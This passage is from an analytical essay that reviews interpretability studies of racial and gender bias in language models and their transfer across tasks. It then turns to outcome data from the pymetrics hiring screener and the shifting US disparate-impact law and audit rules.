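When Shan and Mueller had the model write the label before the word instead of after it, the race result reversed. Every ablation raised racial bias and substantially reduced accuracy on names. For gender, the ablations still reduced bias but also reduced accuracy. The names, professions and labels were the same, so changing the word order was enough to undo the main finding.

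This makes Shan and Mueller's account of the features less convincing. The strongest features fired on dates, numbers, computer code and technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats such formal language as a sign of competence, which it associates with certain groups. But the features might instead help the model produce a list in the required format, which would explain why their effect depended on the order.

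The researchers also tried a task that differed from all five. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the usual gender of the occupation. Removing features found with gender and professions raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 78.5 to 81.4 percent, so accuracy on the other 480 barely changed, as one would expect if the model relied less on stereotypes.

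The choice of features made little difference. All four methods raised accuracy on the difficult sentences to between 78.3 and 79.6 percent. Two of the four sets share no features, yet they gave almost the same improvement. The cause may therefore be something all the ablations share, such as errors in how the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Ablating a random set of features would have tested this.

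Shan and Mueller conclude that bias arises from mechanisms specific to each task, and that no single ablation will work everywhere. Their results support this for Gemma-2-9B, but they could not repeat the ablations on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use.

### How wording changes the important connections

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) used edge attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 to test whether the connections, or edges, behind a bias stay the same when the prompt changes. The nationality prompts covered 224 nationalities in two wordings, such as "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so". The profession prompts covered 320 professions, also in two wordings. One was "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", which the model might continue with "him" or "her".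 In the other, the doctor performed a miracle and everyone praised the doctor.

The top edges for nationality and gender overlapped little or not at all. The two gender wordings shared many of their top edges even though they describe opposite events, while the nationality wordings shared very few even though they mean nearly the same thing.

In the GPT-2 models, the edges may differ between prompts partly because the extra words changed the bias itself. GPT-2 Large leaned towards positive words for 139 nationalities with the short prompt but for only 69 when the prompt included "As expected", so its leaning reversed for at least 70. A change in bias cannot explain the result for Llama-2, which leaned positive for 216 nationalities with both prompts.

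Like Prama and colleagues, Chandna and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Shakespeare changed the top edges, and they say it left the bias itself unchanged.

### What patching those edges did to other tasks

To reduce the bias, they patched between 400 and 3,000 of the top edges, depending on the model, with activations from an altered prompt. They then tested the models on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. These are the results for nationality:

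| Model | Wording | Bias | Grammar | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Short | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| | "As expected" | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | Short | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| | "As expected" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | Short | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| | "As expected" | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |

Patching reduced gender bias by 20 to 29 percent in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 but by less than 3 percent in GPT-2 Large. Performance on the other tasks fell by 0.2 to 10 percent.

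The researchers infer that bias and general language skills share edges, so removing one harms the other. The results in the table fit this for GPT-2 Small, but Llama-2 lost 35 percent of its measured bias on the longer prompts with almost no loss of those skills. The patching method could also explain some of the damage. To patch edges during the grammar test, the researchers took activations from a copy of the sentence with every noun replaced by "XYZ". Activations from a garbled sentence could harm the model's judgement of grammar whether or not the patched edges have any special role in bias. The researchers report no comparison with random edges. Prama and colleagues made one in a later study and found that random edges did similar damage.

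The bias score adds up the probability of positive words or of male words, so it can fall while the gap between nationalities stays the same.

### Racial cues in toxic text and clinical notes

Hu and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for neurons related to race, using two very different kinds of text, toxic statements about minority groups and sentences from hospital notes. Several of the same neurons turned up in both searches, including one in Llama that promotes "African" and "Afro".

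This overlap does not show that the neurons have the same effect in both settings. Hu and colleagues trained a probe to find a direction for each group, then selected neurons in the last four layers whose output vectors pointed the same way. A neuron that promotes the word "African" would be selected with almost any text about Black people. To find out whether that neuron affects the model's output, they had to change its activation during a task, and they did this only with the hospital notes.

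While the models guessed patients' race from indirect clues, the researchers reversed the activations of the neurons tied to explicit racial labels and amplified them fivefold. They then counted how many of the mislabelled patients each model now labelled correctly.

| Model | Most common error | Errors of that kind | Correct after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patients labelled Asian | 27 | 100% |
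| Mistral-7B | White patients labelled Black | 16 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patients labelled Asian | 395 | About 80% |

The original wrong label disappeared, but about a fifth of Llama's cases and a quarter of Mistral's still did not get the right one. Stronger amplification did not help. At twentyfold, Qwen answered "Unknown" for 63 percent of the patients, and Mistral increasingly labelled White patients as Asian.

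Qwen's perfect score covers only patients whom the model had mislabelled, so it does not show whether Qwen could still recognise Asian patients. A model that could no longer write "Asian" would get the same score. The study needed the kind of check that Shan and Mueller made with names.

The models also made different mistakes, apparently for different internal reasons. In Llama, the neurons tied to Asian countries and languages were more active than those tied to explicit labels, but reversing them had less effect. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers need to locate these neurons separately in each model.

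### Stereotype neurons in software engineering

Voria, Openja and colleagues (*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, 2026) tested whether switching off neurons linked to stereotypes harms a model's performance on unrelated tasks. They turned sentences from CrowS-Pairs into 1,018 short statements of stereotypes, such as that young people lack a work ethic, and found the neurons in BERT that contributed most to each one. They then switched these neurons off and tested the model on five software engineering tasks, including detecting rude comments and sorting requirements.

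Accuracy fell by an average of 23 points on judging sentiment and 20 points on judging tone, and changed little on the requirements tasks. The entire drop on sentiment and tone came from the version of BERT that had not been trained for those tasks, whose scores on them mean little anyway. The accuracy of the trained versions did not change.

The neurons were also less specific to particular stereotypes than the researchers suggest. Switching them off made the four original BERT models less confident about the targeted stereotypes, but the effect on unrelated stereotypes was 67 to 87 percent as large. Since none of the five tasks measured how the model treats different groups, the experiment shows how the edit affected task performance but not whether it made any software decision fairer.

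### From financial advice to purchases

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested transfer more directly. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the kind of advice people might actually seek from a model, and changed only the name of the person the advice was about. When asked about a purchase, for example, the model estimated a different price for Hunter Becker than for Jamal Washington.

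Researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they contributed to the model's processing of each prompt, and selected those that ranked high for Black-associated names but not for White-associated ones. When they switched these neurons off and tested the model in the same context they had used to select them, the average bias fell close to zero. However, switching off neurons selected using financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40 percent.

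Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. They argue that a developer who edits a general-purpose model cannot remove the context-specific part for every future use, so the law should place some responsibility on the companies that deploy the model. The experiment covers only one model, but a drop from nearly complete success to 40 percent is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fix a lending tool by editing neurons identified in another context.

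Other studies report more encouraging transfer. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used just three yes-or-no questions about race and problem-solving to find neurons. Strengthening those neurons also reduced other racial stereotypes. *I CAN Debias* (2026) looked for neurons that help a model counteract its own biases. In three models, neurons found with gender prompts had the strongest effect on other kinds of bias, while those found with nationality prompts were never the best choice. Both studies tested transfer from one kind of stereotype to another, which is a smaller change than going from stereotypes to decisions.

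*Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that some biases persist across tasks. It reports moderate to strong correlations between the biases of pre-trained models and their biases after prompting, in pronoun resolution and question answering. But a model can show the same bias on two tasks for different internal reasons, so these correlations do not mean that one edit would fix both.

### What a transfer test should contain

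If a developer has used word lists to find gender features and wants to remove those features from a hiring tool, they should test the edit on three further tasks.

- **A held-out task.** The developer should not have used it to find the features or to decide how many to remove. It should also have a different format, since reversing the order of words and labels was enough to change Shan and Mueller's results. Winogender would be a reasonable choice.
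- **A task where gender matters legitimately.** The edited model should still know which names are usually women's and use the right pronouns. This task should resemble the stereotype test closely enough that general damage would show up in both.
- **A realistic decision.** The developer should use real résumés in matched pairs, with the job description and company details that the tool will see. They should measure the gap in interview rates, how many individual decisions change with the name, and whether the model still prefers stronger candidates.

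The decision studied has to be the one the tool will make, because the factors that influence a model can differ even between similar decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a formal writing style affected three models' loan decisions. Their tests on hiring and university admissions suggested that the effect was specific to the task or the model. Applicants' proficiency in English affected decisions in several tasks, but the models' stated reasoning mentioned it in hiring and not in loan decisions.

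Each task also needs the usual comparison with random features, and enough answers that the result doesn't depend on just three of them. Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit has already passed much of this test, since they computed their directions from invented scenarios and closed the gaps on real résumés. An easy next step would be to ask the edited models to identify the gender of the names on those résumés.

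## What only outcome data from deployed systems can show

A hiring model could pass every test in the last section and still recommend one group far less often than another once real people apply. To detect this, researchers need records of who applied and what the model recommended. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained such records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

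pymetrics does not score résumés. Applicants play up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each role, the company trains a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5, on average about 58 percent. The researchers treat the others as rejected, because an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at them.

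### The four-fifths rule

In US employment law, a selection procedure has adverse impact if it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. As a rule of thumb, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 White applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant, with a z-score of at least 1.96:

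z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5

The 0.51 is the selection rate for both groups combined. With 50 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would fall to 1.8 and the gap would not be statistically significant.

### Gaps that pooled data hid

Across the whole dataset, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of applications from White people, 56.8 percent from Hispanic people, 53.3 percent from Asian people and 52.5 percent from Black people. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above the threshold. The company's researchers had earlier pooled the data the same way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

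US guidelines apply the test to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratios again for each position with enough applicants.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
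| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. (The summary gives the 26 and 15 percent figures as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.) With invented numbers, the arithmetic could look like this:

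| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

In the real data, even grouping positions by occupation hid the gaps everywhere except in architecture and engineering.

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. Among hundreds of positions, some will show a large gap by luck, so the researchers corrected for this. The share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6 percent without the correction. Only 0.5 percent of positions had adverse impact against White applicants after the correction.

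Missing data is a bigger concern, because about 62 percent of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, but people who state their race may also differ from people who don't, which could bias the ratios in either direction. Many applicants were also outside the United States, and London is the most common city in the data. The four-fifths rule therefore serves here as a benchmark, and the results do not establish that any employer broke US law.

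### What a model's internals leave out

No study of neurons could have found these gaps, because an impact ratio depends on things outside the model, such as the cut-off score. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In the first group, 80 score above 0.5 and 50 score above 0.65. In the second, 70 score above 0.5 and 30 score above 0.65. The impact ratio is 0.88 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.60 with a cut-off of 0.65. The employer can therefore create adverse impact by moving the cut-off, without changing the model's weights. This matters in practice for pymetrics, since some of its clients sort applicants into three or five tiers instead of two.

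The ratio also depends on who applies. If a rival employer starts recruiting the strongest Black candidates, the selection rate for the remaining Black applicants may fall, even though the model would give each person the same score as before. A researcher could see this by running the real applicants through the model, but would then be using outcome data and would not need to examine the neurons.

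In this case, a search for a race direction might have found little, because the games contain no explicit questions about race, the models do not receive names, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the games predict success at work, so their data cannot show whether the rejected applicants were as well suited to the jobs as those who passed.

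### The same applicant at several employers

A model's weights also contain no record of how many employers use it. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used. An applicant who scores too low on one of these models at one company gets the same score at any other company that uses it. Different pymetrics models can also give similar results, because pymetrics stores an applicant's game play and reuses it for 330 days.

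Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If the four positions had screened independently and each had rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average rate in the data, only about 3 percent of people would have been rejected by all four. Total rejection was also more common, for every number of applications, than predicted by a more careful baseline that used the rejection rates of the actual positions. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected by all ten.

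They attribute this to the shared vendor, partly because they found no such excess in an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so no invented applicant had much reason to be rejected everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, and some would do badly even with several independent screeners. The data shows that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor.

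In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers limited applicants to a plausible range of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

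### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without enough justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

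A disparate-impact case has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from within the Justice Department, explains:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

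The pymetrics ratios are relevant only to the first step. Bommasani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the employers as well.

### What a race direction could prove in court

To prove disparate treatment, an applicant has to show that race made a difference to the decision. If a researcher neutralises a race direction in a hiring model and the result for a rejected applicant changes to an interview, that is some evidence that race affected the decision. Such evidence would be most useful where the application signals race more subtly than through a name. The employer could reply that the direction also carries social class, and the applicant would struggle to answer without comparisons with random directions. Steering at many times the natural difference would be even weaker evidence.

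Disparate treatment concerns the employer's reasons, but an employer who bought a model may not know that it favors some races over others. Courts have not settled how to treat a racial preference that nobody at the company chose or knew about. Continuing to use the model after an audit revealed the preference would look much more like a choice.

A race direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for disparate impact. A model can encode race without lowering any group's selection rate, and one group can be rejected more often even when the model never receives a name. Internal analysis might help with the third step, since an edited model that selected equally good employees with a smaller racial gap could be the alternative practice. But the applicant would have to show the smaller gap among real applicants, whose qualifications vary, and not only on matched pairs of résumés.

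These rules may also protect applicants who lose out when a model favours Black and female candidates, as several did in laboratory tests. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not face a higher burden in disparate-treatment cases. It is less clear whether they can bring disparate-impact claims. The legal scholar Richard Primus wrote in 2003 that such claims cannot be based on practices that disadvantage historically dominant groups. The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees, arguing that the reasoning in *Ames* applies to disparate-impact claims too.

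### Could the repair count as discrimination?

An employer who edits a model to close a racial gap might face a claim from the group that the model had favoured. The closest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters outscored other candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

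The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and holds that even a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reading, a developer who adjusts a model until Black and White interview rates match would be taking a legal risk, whatever technique they used.

Karvonen and Marks's edit is harder to classify than a quota. It applies the same formula to every applicant, and the employer can use it without knowing anyone's race. Like hiding names, it is meant to stop race from affecting decisions, and the Office lists blind auditions among the practices it presumes to be job-related. But the developer needs racial labels to compute the direction, will probably judge the edit by the racial gap, and can foresee that the favoured group will get fewer interviews.

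Timing may also matter, because New Haven acted after it knew who had passed, while a developer would normally edit a model before anyone applied. The edit would be much harder to defend if the employer applied it only to one group's applications, because the employer would then be treating people differently by race when making the decision. The Office's opinion does not discuss AI models, so applying it to activation edits is an extrapolation.

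Older precedent is more permissive. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black employees as a temporary remedy for severe underrepresentation. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that *Weber* still stands but predicts that the government will scrutinise programmes that consider race. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings may have weakened the precedent. Its opinion states the executive branch's position. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that no court has yet considered the opinion's proposed reading of Title VII.

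### What current rules ask of auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to report impact ratios, but it may let a vendor pool data in a way that hides disparities. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor data from multiple employers, and that the official worked example appears to merge all of it. If pymetrics's data had been audited this way, the lowest racial impact ratio could have been 0.90. The researchers recommend calculating the ratios for each position. They also cite research that found the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

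The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default, which places duties on both the provider and the employer that deploys the system. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing rules on disparate impact might apply to AI selection tools. In September 2025, the agency told its field offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency also cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and economists who worked on such cases.

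The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into decisions based on race. Under its standard, aptitude tests and similar requirements would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. An employer could argue that screening games are a form of aptitude test, so even a large and well-documented gap might not lead to liability.

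In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing them would not repeal the three-step test, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Epstein Becker Green notes that employees can still sue in federal court and that many states have their own laws.

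Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows argues that civil rights law is right to judge any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires. AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and until Congress passes new laws, Burrows sees existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable. Internal analysis could help an employer explain why a model rejects people, but it cannot settle the two sides' disagreement about what should follow from an unequal outcome.

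### Who holds the data and the weights

Public outcome data may soon become scarcer. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers in ten broad job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The agency argued that it does not need the data to enforce the law and that collecting it may encourage discrimination. The pymetrics findings could not have come from these reports, which count employees rather than applicants, but researchers would still lose a way to spot employers whose workforces look unusual.

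Vendors have better records but rarely share them. pymetrics agreed that it could not edit or veto Bommasani and colleagues' research, though it kept some company information confidential. The researchers did not need to look inside the models because pymetrics ran the simulated applications for them. They worry that publishing their results will discourage other vendors from cooperating, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

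Without a vendor's cooperation, outsiders can test a hiring product only as a customer would. For *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International created ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied to every listing with the same CV. On both platforms, the scores varied between listings, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. An auditor who changed only the name on the CV and ran each version once could mistake this variation for discrimination, or miss real discrimination because of it, so matched-pair tests of such a product need many repeats.

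Privacy International also could not determine whether Talenteria relied entirely on OpenAI's ChatGPT or used its own model for some tasks. An interpretability researcher would not know which model to study, and could not access its activations in either case. The interpretability experiments on hiring, lending and clinical decisions used open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for the larger closed models that employers can buy, or for classifiers like those pymetrics uses, which do not process language.

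Evaluators embedded in an AI laboratory could examine a closed model's activations if their agreement allowed it and covered fairness. They still would not learn who applied for which job, what cut-off each employer set, or whom each employer hired, because employers and their vendors hold those records.
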